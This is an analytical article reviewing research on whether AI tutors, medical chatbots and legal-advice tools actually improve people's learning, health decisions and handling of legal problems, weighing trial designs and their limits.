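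The cheapest AI tutor, Gemma 4 31B, met the equivalence margin on its own. It cost about half a cent for each point a student gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. Both figures understate the cost of the gains due to tutoring, because they count the whole rise in scores between the two tests. At $75 an hour, $4.81 a point implies a rise of nearly 16 points, but students with human tutors finished less than 7 points ahead of the control group. More than half of the rise therefore seems to have come from going over mistakes and taking a similar test again. After allowing for this, the AI tutor would still be hundreds of times cheaper.

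Northcutt and colleagues also searched the transcripts for six teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their reasoning or letting them attempt a problem before showing a solution. Models from the same company had similar scores, and no two companies' ranges overlapped. The researchers think each company's training practices may be responsible. If so, a very large number of students get one company's teaching style, even when they switch between its models. Teaching style did not seem to matter much in this trial, since some models with low scores for these habits still produced gains like those of human tutors. Quick replies may have compensated for the low scores. In maths, they were associated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains.

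Handshake AI, part of the careers platform Handshake, ran and funded the trial and recruited paid participants through the platform. The trial had no group that worked through GRE questions alone, so some of the tutors' advantage may come from practice. Nobody tested the students again later.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested whether learning gains lasted. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half were allowed to use AI, and around 70% of those did, nearly always ChatGPT. On an immediate test without AI, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. On a surprise test a week later, the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD).

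Both figures are less certain than they look. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but a gap as large as the one on that test would arise by chance about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.068).

The researchers read the chat logs to see how students had used AI. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each type of user and students who had no access.

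| | AI mostly explained | AI explained and wrote | AI mostly wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI users | 61% | 27% | 9% |
| Essay written with AI | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| Test the same day | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Test a week later | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI write their essays handed in by far the best ones, but they showed no benefit a week later. The theory of offloading predicts this pattern, though the last column covers only about six people. They had also chosen to delegate the work, and may have cared less about the subject from the start.

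### Better practice, no better exams

The best-known warning is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment at a large secondary school in Turkey. One group of pupils practised maths with a plain version of GPT-4, another used a tutor version with hints designed by teachers and instructions to withhold answers, and a third had no AI. The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost.

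During practice, plain GPT-4 raised pupils' marks by 48%, and the tutor version, which withheld answers, raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Contractor and Reyes, who give the sample as 839 pupils, convert this to −0.19 SD, or about five marks out of 100, and get −0.01 SD for the tutor version. Withholding answers therefore removed the harm, but pupils who used the tutor version learned no more than pupils who had no AI.

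A university trial found something similar. Two papers from Carnegie Mellon University describe a course on writing mathematical proofs: Chen, Judicke and colleagues' *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) and *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), which is largely by the same researchers. Both report 308 students enrolled, 155 volunteers, and the same software and timetable, so they almost certainly describe one trial and should count once.

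Half the volunteers got the software after the first exam and the rest after the second. The software included a chatbot and a tool that commented on students' attempts at proofs. While only the first group had access, its homework marks were higher than the other group's, by 2.71 points in the earlier analysis and 2.56 in the later one. Neither analysis found a significant difference on the second exam.

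Once everyone had access, each extra 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with an exam mark about 3 points lower, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier marks and confidence. Use of the feedback tool, which required students to make an attempt first, was not associated with lower marks. The later paper recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. This recommendation goes further than the evidence, because students who lacked confidence or were already struggling used the chatbot more. The earlier paper warns against concluding that the chatbot lowered anyone's marks.

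The trial also shows how hard it is to make a chatbot withhold answers. The chatbot was instructed to give hints and avoid complete proof steps, and two people who checked 80 conversations judged that it had always done so. Yet in an example from the later paper, it gives the crucial factorisation to a student who keeps pressing and finally types "Tell me the answer".

### AI tutors under a teacher's supervision

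In the trials with the closest human supervision, AI did at least as well as the alternatives. The LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Pupils who got a maths question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats, while in the rest Google's LearnLM model drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

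Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a chat that LearnLM had drafted, 60.7% after one with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The plausible range for LearnLM's lead over human tutors was −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the trial is much stronger evidence that LearnLM's chats outperform written hints than that they outperform human tutors.

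The tutors sent about three quarters of the model's drafts unchanged or nearly so, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace. The model kept asking probing questions after pupils had understood, and some pupils got frustrated and lost interest. A pupil using the same model alone might have quit, so the result applies to the model and tutor together.

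In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The trial, *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026), enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classes and found a gain of 0.26 SD over classes that carried on as usual. Google helped run both trials of its own models, but the result fits *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of research on AI and maths learning, which finds AI most promising when it is part of regular teaching.

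In a larger trial in rural China, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026, *Putting AI to the Test*) randomly assigned 8,647 primary pupils in 315 classes to exercises that AI tailored to each pupil, to untailored computer exercises, or to other activities. The tailored exercises did not significantly raise achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a trivial gain. The trial tested practice software rather than a conversational adviser, so it is weak evidence about chatbots, but it casts doubt on a common argument for AI tutors, that tailoring work to each pupil is valuable in itself.

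### Why the results differ

Taken together, the trials suggest that students learn modestly more with AI. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that compared students who studied with and without AI on tests taken without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. Some of the trials found harm, and most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what students were asked to do, who decided how they used the AI, and how long they spent.

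Students in *StudentBench* had nothing to hand in, so they had no reason to get the AI to do their work, whereas pupils in the Turkish school had problems to solve and a tool that would solve them. The 334 university students in Berlin who took part in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also had nothing to hand in. They studied part of an economics textbook for 25 minutes. The researchers expected students to learn most if they read alone for ten minutes before getting an AI tutor. Instead, students who had the tutor throughout gained 0.34 SD over those with only the textbook, while the delayed group gained 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as they got the tutor. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance (*p* = 0.066), but the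 result gives no support to the idea that simply limiting access is the remedy.

Design can change how students use such a tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards explanations or their own effort, for example by giving them a tutor that withheld answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of the experiments, this improved later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam marks. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose to ask for hints with people who chose to ask for answers.

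Outside a trial, students also decide how long to work. A simple way to see why this matters is:

learning = time spent × learning per minute

In Contractor and Reyes's study, the first term was nearly constant because most students used the full 35 minutes with or without AI, so the study measures the second term. At home, though, students often use AI to save time.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for that effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an American maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school pupils and 9% among middle-school pupils. It hardly fell among ten- and eleven-year-olds. If learning were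 proportional to time, AI would have had to raise college students' learning per minute by 37% to make up for the lost time.

It apparently did not. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% on supervised college placement tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones over the same period. A change in the curriculum or the students would be unlikely to move the two results in opposite directions, so AI is the most likely explanation. But the researchers could not see which students used AI, and the records of practice time and test results come from different groups of students.

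The size of the loss is also uncertain. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that correct answers on supervised tests fell from about 80% to 60% and equates this with a 25% fall in the odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% correct means odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% correct rather than 60%. The study's margin of error runs from almost no fall in the odds to a 44% fall. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

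A study of Chinese secondary pupils, cited by Contractor and Reyes, found a similar result. Pupils who used AI lost marks mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework. Those who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI did just as well as them in exams.

Students may misjudge how much AI helps them learn. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close to the actual effect. The benefits may also depend on self-discipline. In Berlin, the AI tutor helped most when students started with little knowledge but said they were not prone to procrastinate. Giving everyone a tutor could therefore help weaker students who work steadily but do little for those who procrastinate.

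### What the trials have not measured

Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few months. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many earlier studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, but that cannot show what happens to a child who uses an AI tutor from age eight to eighteen. The ALEKS records cover several years, but they compare successive groups of students and do not follow the same students as they grow up. More intensive trials are coming, including *Learning with Machines* (Chen, 2026), registered in July, which gives ninth-grade pupils in eight rural schools two hours a day with the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

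The tests are also narrow. Fractions, proofs and multiple-choice questions have right answers, and a student can do well on them without being able to judge whether a source is reliable or an argument is sound. None of these trials measured whether years of asking an AI tutor make people better or worse at such judgements. An exam in fractions also would not measure whether an AI history tutor's summaries had changed pupils' opinions.

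The trials also did not establish how often students accept a tutor's mistakes. In *StudentBench*, students disputed about 11% of the answers that GPT-5.4 mini gave to its own maths practice problems, the highest rate of any tutor. Some of the disputed answers were presumably right, and the researchers did not check how many wrong answers students accepted.

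## Do people make better health decisions with AI?

A patient who asks an AI adviser about a numb hand has to decide whether to go to hospital, book an appointment or wait. Most researchers have measured whether a model can name the illness when they give it the whole case, which is easier than measuring whether patients decide well. A model may name illnesses better than a doctor and still not help patients, because patients have to tell it the right things and then act on the right part of its reply.

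### Diagnosis from a complete case

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Microsoft AI announced the results in October in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. Doctors who could not look things up got 22% of the hard cases right, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

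An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the researchers turned 304 published cases into a simulation:

1. The doctor or AI system gets a few opening details about a patient.
2. The doctor or system asks questions and orders tests, each with a realistic cost.
3. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the case file. If the original doctors never ran a test, it makes up a plausible result.
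4. A "judge" program compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

MAI-DxO uses a language model to play a panel of doctors with different roles, who choose the next question or test together.

This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, but the gatekeeper answers from a complete file, whereas a real patient may forget when the pain began. Each of the hard cases also ended in a diagnosis notable enough for a leading journal to publish, so they show little about how often the system would raise a false alarm over an ordinary headache. 박 also reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals would give such cases to specialists or teams, not to a lone generalist.

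Similarly, in a study reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model given emergency patients' profiles and histories got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. The best systems now appear to diagnose from written cases better than generalist doctors. But as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, Microsoft's simulation did not show what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

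### What people did with the same knowledge

The main evidence on patients' decisions comes from a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario.

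The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to each imagine themselves in two of the scenarios. Some discussed the scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Everyone chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition was named.

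| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one in just under half of cases. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition.

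The groups did not differ significantly on the more important question of what to do. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time overall, and all groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

These results count against the optimists' argument that an AI adviser is at least as good as the help people would otherwise have. In this trial, the alternative was free, required no appointment and worked at least as well. But Britain has an unusually good public source of health information, and chatbots might compare better in countries without one.

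### One headache, step by step

In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency care. A model given the whole scenario has every clue, but a participant could lose some at each of four steps.

First, the participant has to decide which details matter. The scenarios deliberately include extra facts about the person's lifestyle and medical history, as real cases do. A participant who sees the night out as the main clue may already suspect a hangover.

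Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the participants' conversations with the chatbot, covering all ten scenarios. In 16 of them, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information, and in just seven of those 16 did the participant mention further symptoms later.

The chatbot's answer then depends heavily on the wording. Bean and colleagues write in a summary of the trial that the word "suddenly", for example, could dramatically change the advice about a headache. In an extreme case, two participants sent very similar messages about this scenario, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

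Finally, the participant has to choose from what the chatbot suggests. In the trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the model's answer to the full scenario and its conversation with a person. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. More of the loss therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. People ignored some of what the chatbot told them, as sceptics would expect, but they were poor at telling which parts to ignore.

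Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The models usually got passing scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

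The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but they doubt that better exam scores will automatically help users. The participants were paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms. A real patient can check whether his neck is stiff and has more reason to keep asking questions, though he may be in pain or frightened.

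### Emergency advice from newer systems

OpenAI launched a dedicated health service, ChatGPT Health, for a limited group of users in January 2026. The first independent test, described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), used 60 written scenarios from 21 medical specialties. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and insurance, and whether a friend played down the symptoms, which gave 960 conversations.

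In one study, ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it recommended less urgent care in more than half of the cases that doctors said needed emergency care. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its suicide-crisis alerts were also unreliable.

The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies rests on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that emergency care was the only correct answer in just four of the 60 scenarios. Two described asthma attacks, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each scenario had 16 versions, giving 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, including 28 about asthma. ChatGPT Health therefore under-triaged the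 asthma cases 88% of the time but the diabetes cases only 16% of the time, and the overall rate would be quite different if other illnesses had been chosen.

The original test also told the system to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 scenarios to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format.

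| | Original exam-style prompt | Patient's wording, answer in prose | Patient's wording, answer in one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice matched the doctors' standard, all 60 scenarios | 81.8% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Emergency under-triaged, four scenarios | 17% | 50% | 21% |

When the models under-triaged an emergency in prose answers, they always advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner, usually the same day. For the diabetes scenario without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scoring system counted this as too slow, but a doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe.

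This makes the newer models look safer than the 50% figure alone does, but this kind of advice relies heavily on the patient. In 60% of the prose answers across all 60 scenarios, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the model did not know. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people often failed to supply missing information or to pick out the right part of an answer. Someone who remembers "get seen today" but forgets the part about ketones may go to a clinic when she needs a hospital.

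Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study casts doubt on the 51.6% as a measure of real-world danger, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT Health is safe. They could not test the product itself, which was unavailable in Australia, and they used no human participants. Newer models also still make serious errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models under-triaged some cases and made major safety errors.

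### Real patients, and whether the gap has narrowed

Google has tested AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses, on people who were actually ill. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Their doctors then received a transcript and summary. The researchers checked medical records eight weeks later and found a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments.

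AMIE had included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, among up to seven suggestions for 90% of these patients. It was in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. Doctors who rated the plans without knowing their source found AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective.

AMIE asks patients questions based on the illnesses it is considering, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections. This addresses the first source of loss in the Oxford trial, where patients had to decide for themselves what to mention. AMIE's top-three score is only slightly above the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the older models mentioned a relevant condition. But its task was harder, because it had to find the single final diagnosis, while the older models only had to mention any condition on a list compiled by four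 doctors.

The diagnostic figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the researchers relied on a clinician's judgement. AMIE tended to score higher for this group. The patients' doctors had received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, which may have influenced some of them.

The safety result is also limited. A doctor watched every chat live and never had to stop one, although supervisors stepped in with comments three times, once after AMIE described a past operation as still to come. By the usual rule of thumb, no stops in 100 chats means the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would miss many emergencies. The researchers also excluded mental health complaints and required patients to use a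 computer instead of a phone.

Most importantly, the study had no control group and did not measure whether patients made better decisions. All the patients already had an appointment. The study shows that a newer system can get useful information from real patients, but the larger loss in Bean and colleagues' trial came when people had to use the answer.

Studies of online symptom checkers come closer to measuring what people do. Cheng (2026), in a summary for 2 Minute Medicine, describes research by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both what patients intended to do and the care they got. After using an AI symptom-assessment platform, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This is encouraging for purpose-built tools but may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, which leave more of the questioning to the user.

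*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses a larger dataset of 116,890 completed sessions on the Symptomate website in 2025. Users chose between a fixed questionnaire and a chat with a language model, and could say what care they intended to seek. Because users chose the format themselves, any difference between the two groups may come from who chose each format rather than from the format itself. Users who said they intended to see a doctor also may not have gone. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four eligible studies, all of older tools that follow fixed rules.

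Patients may now make better use of the medical knowledge in these models, since newer systems give better advice and can ask better questions. But none of these studies compares patients' decisions with and without a current general-purpose chatbot, so they cannot show how large any improvement is. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models and patients who are actually deciding whether to seek care would be much more informative than testing models on more exams.

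### What connected medical records may change

In July 2026 OpenAI opened its health service to adults across the United States, including those on the free plan. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect Apple Health and records from American hospital systems, and ChatGPT can then use data on their medicines, test results, recent visits, sleep and activity in any conversation. People using the earlier version had to open a separate health area, but more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it.

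More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. A month before the feature's American launch, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that richer and better-educated people were more likely to use chatbots for health. If the same people are also more likely to connect their records, the feature will mostly improve advice for those who already have good access to doctors.

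Americans in the same survey were more doubtful about chatbots as emotional support. For stress, 29% thought chatbots did more harm than good, 22% thought the opposite, and 31% were unsure. Opinions were more negative for loneliness and depression. Respondents were judging other people's use as well as their own, so the results do not show how well chatbots work.

Connected records could reduce how much patients have to remember and explain. A woman who asks about tiredness may not think to mention a blood test from March, but ChatGPT could compare it with a new one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results suggest that such information might be valuable. When models answered in prose, their advice matched the doctors' standard in 84.7% of scenarios that included measurements such as vital signs or blood results, and in 72.6% of those that described only symptoms and history.

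However, those measurements were taken during the illness being assessed. A hospital record mostly contains old results, and it cannot show that tonight's headache came on suddenly. A watch might record a fast heart rate, but the patient still has to describe the pain. More data could also cause different mistakes. In the scenarios with measurements, the models' errors leaned towards recommending too much care, whereas with symptoms alone they leaned slightly towards too little.

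Records can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on a patient's list after they have stopped taking it, and asks users to correct such errors and check important details against the original source. A personalised answer based on an outdated record may be harder to doubt than a general one, because it refers to the patient's own details.

By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using connected records, unless users choose to always allow it. OpenAI says it does not use this information to train its main models or target advertising. It also says that doctors tested the feature extensively and that newer models do better on its evaluations, including at recognising when someone needs urgent care. Those evaluations measure the quality of the answers, not whether people understand them or go to hospital when they should.

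### Harms that accuracy scores miss

A simple accuracy score doesn't show whether an AI adviser's mistakes are too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose two advisers each give the right advice to 80 out of 100 people. One sends the other 20 to hospital with colds, which mostly wastes time and money. The second tells 20 people with chest pain to rest at home, which could kill someone. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests, the models' prose answers were too cautious slightly more often than they were not cautious enough.

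Delayed care is especially hard to detect because a skipped visit may look like a success. If some of the people in the Gallup survey who skipped a visit because of AI advice had early pneumonia, the harm would appear later in hospital records, with nothing to link it to that advice. Researchers would need to follow both users and similar non-users and find out how ill each person was when they sought care.

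Studies of wrong answers do not fill this gap. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4.0 was given incomplete descriptions of symptoms, like those a real patient might give. Both experts and non-experts judged only 31% of its 94 answers correct. But the researchers did not measure how often anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late, so the result shows a risk but not its consequences. A largely accurate answer can also leave out a crucial warning. In another study in the same review, six chatbots averaged about 80% accuracy on chronic cough but overlooked important clinical information.

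False reassurance can do harm even when the patient has doubts. Someone who is reluctant to go to hospital needs only a plausible reason to wait, and a reply that lists three harmless causes before a dangerous one gives them that reason. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people tended to underestimate how serious their situation was, and chatbots did not significantly change this in either direction.

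The effect on trust in doctors is less clear. Patients in the Boston study were surveyed about their attitude to AI, not to doctors. It was more favourable after they used AMIE, but they answered the questions after a doctor had gone through the chat with them and corrected any errors, a check that people at home don't get. The doctors found the transcript helpful in preparing for 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it beforehand, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

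A good transcript may save patients from repeating their story and leave more time to discuss treatment. But patients may arrive expecting tests that their doctor thinks unnecessary. Reviewers found AMIE's plans less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors' own, so the doctor will sometimes be right to refuse them. A patient who trusts the chatbot more than the doctor may see the refusal as carelessness.

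## Do people handle legal problems better with AI?

People with legal problems, like people with medical ones, rarely know which details matter. Unlike a medical symptom, though, an eviction notice means different things in different places. A legal adviser has to work out which country's, state's or city's rules apply, which facts those rules depend on, and when each deadline falls. The adviser also has to judge whether the person should fight the case. A tenant with a good defence may still do better to accept two more months in the flat than to risk losing in court. The better choice depends on his savings and the local judges as much as on the law.

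### An eviction notice

Suppose a tenant in an American city tells a chatbot that he has had an eviction notice and asks how long he has. A general answer can help him a great deal, especially if he was about to move out that night. It can explain that a landlord usually needs a court order and cannot simply change the locks, that the tenant should keep his rent records, and that he must not ignore anything from a court.

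Now suppose the paper is a court summons that arrived eight days ago, and his state allows ten days to answer. (These deadlines are invented, and real ones vary.) The chatbot assumes the paper is a landlord's notice, tells him he has 30 days, and suggests a polite letter to the landlord. He sends the letter and stops worrying. Two days later the deadline passes, and the court can enter a default judgment, a ruling against someone who did not respond. The advice was right for a landlord's notice, and asking who sent the paper would have exposed the mistake.

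Courts do not reliably protect people who fail to answer a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them because of serious defects in the claim, and should have awarded less money in 10%. A chatbot could therefore do some good just by persuading people to answer on time. AI can also help courts review these cases. Reviewers made up to 62% fewer errors on the checks that needed the most searching when they used an AI assistant that cited the case documents.

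### Advice people would act on

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put 18 short problems to ChatGPT-4o and to three British lawyers, who specialised in traffic, planning and property law. In one, a landlord had agreed in conversation to a tenant's dog but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT replied that the spoken consent could have changed the contract if there was evidence of it. The lawyer thought this would be hard to argue, and added that if the lease allowed changes only in writing, a Supreme Court ruling made that restriction binding. The tenant had not said whether the lease contained that restriction.

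When a homeowner asked about a metal fence that the council had rejected, ChatGPT advised him to do as the council said. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, except in special cases such as a conservation area or a listed building. If the lawyer was right, ChatGPT may have talked the homeowner out of a fence he was entitled to build.

Volunteers living in the UK rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9.

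| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

The preference for ChatGPT was small, but the researchers found it again when they repeated the test. When people knew the source, the preference was no longer statistically significant.

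In a third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or an AI had written each text. They could tell the two apart, as the paper's subtitle states, but only just. Given one text of each kind, they would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but scored as harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while models often sound overconfident. They did not test either explanation. Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the advice participants preferred may not have been worse. Participants also did not have to act on it. The format put the lawyers at a disadvantage, because they rarely advise a client in one paragraph without asking questions first.

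### Exams, drafts and invented cases

Models have known enough law to pass exams since 2023. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, cite research in which GPT-4 scored about 297 on a simulated bar exam, above the pass mark everywhere in the United States. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 averaged 83% at spotting the legal issue and 75% at interpretation. Newer models are more capable, but an exam question, like a written medical case, includes facts that a tenant asking for advice might leave out. In a paper described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Ho and coauthors propose independent tests in areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a consumer chatbot.

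Models are better suited to drafting. The National Center for State Courts asked a chatbot to write a claim against a contractor in Arkansas who had taken $25,000 for a bathroom and never done the work. The center called the result a "decent petition" that needed only minor changes. Americans have no right to a lawyer in civil cases, so a homeowner who can't afford one must otherwise write the claim herself or drop it.

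AI may also invent the earlier cases that a legal document cites. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions in which a party relied on invented or distorted material from AI. In a typical entry, an Israeli litigant without a lawyer submitted false quotations and misrepresented a case in 2025, and the judge denied the motion. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). An earlier count in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* was 712, about 90% of them from 2025.

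People without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases in October 2025, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison quotes. Many of the rest involved lawyers.

Charlotin's database is a poor guide to how often AI invents cases, because a filing gets in only if someone checks the citation, a judge mentions the problem and somebody tells Charlotin. The count could triple because more people use AI, courts check more carefully, or the database is better known. It also misses mistakes that may harm people more, such as failing to tell a tenant that he has a defence.

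### More lawsuits, but little sign of more wins

The clearest change is that more people sue without a lawyer. Excluding prisoners' cases, they filed about 11% of civil cases in American federal courts from 2005 to 2022 and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Shah and Levy found that the rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and was almost absent in areas such as patents. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so there is no sign that people are abandoning lawyers in large numbers.

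This pattern is consistent with AI having made drafting easier, but everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy neglect other causes, such as the economy. The economy alone is not a very convincing explanation, since the share hardly moved during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

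Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 3,896 in 2025. People facing eviction are defendants, usually in state courts, so the federal figures provide little evidence on whether AI helps them.

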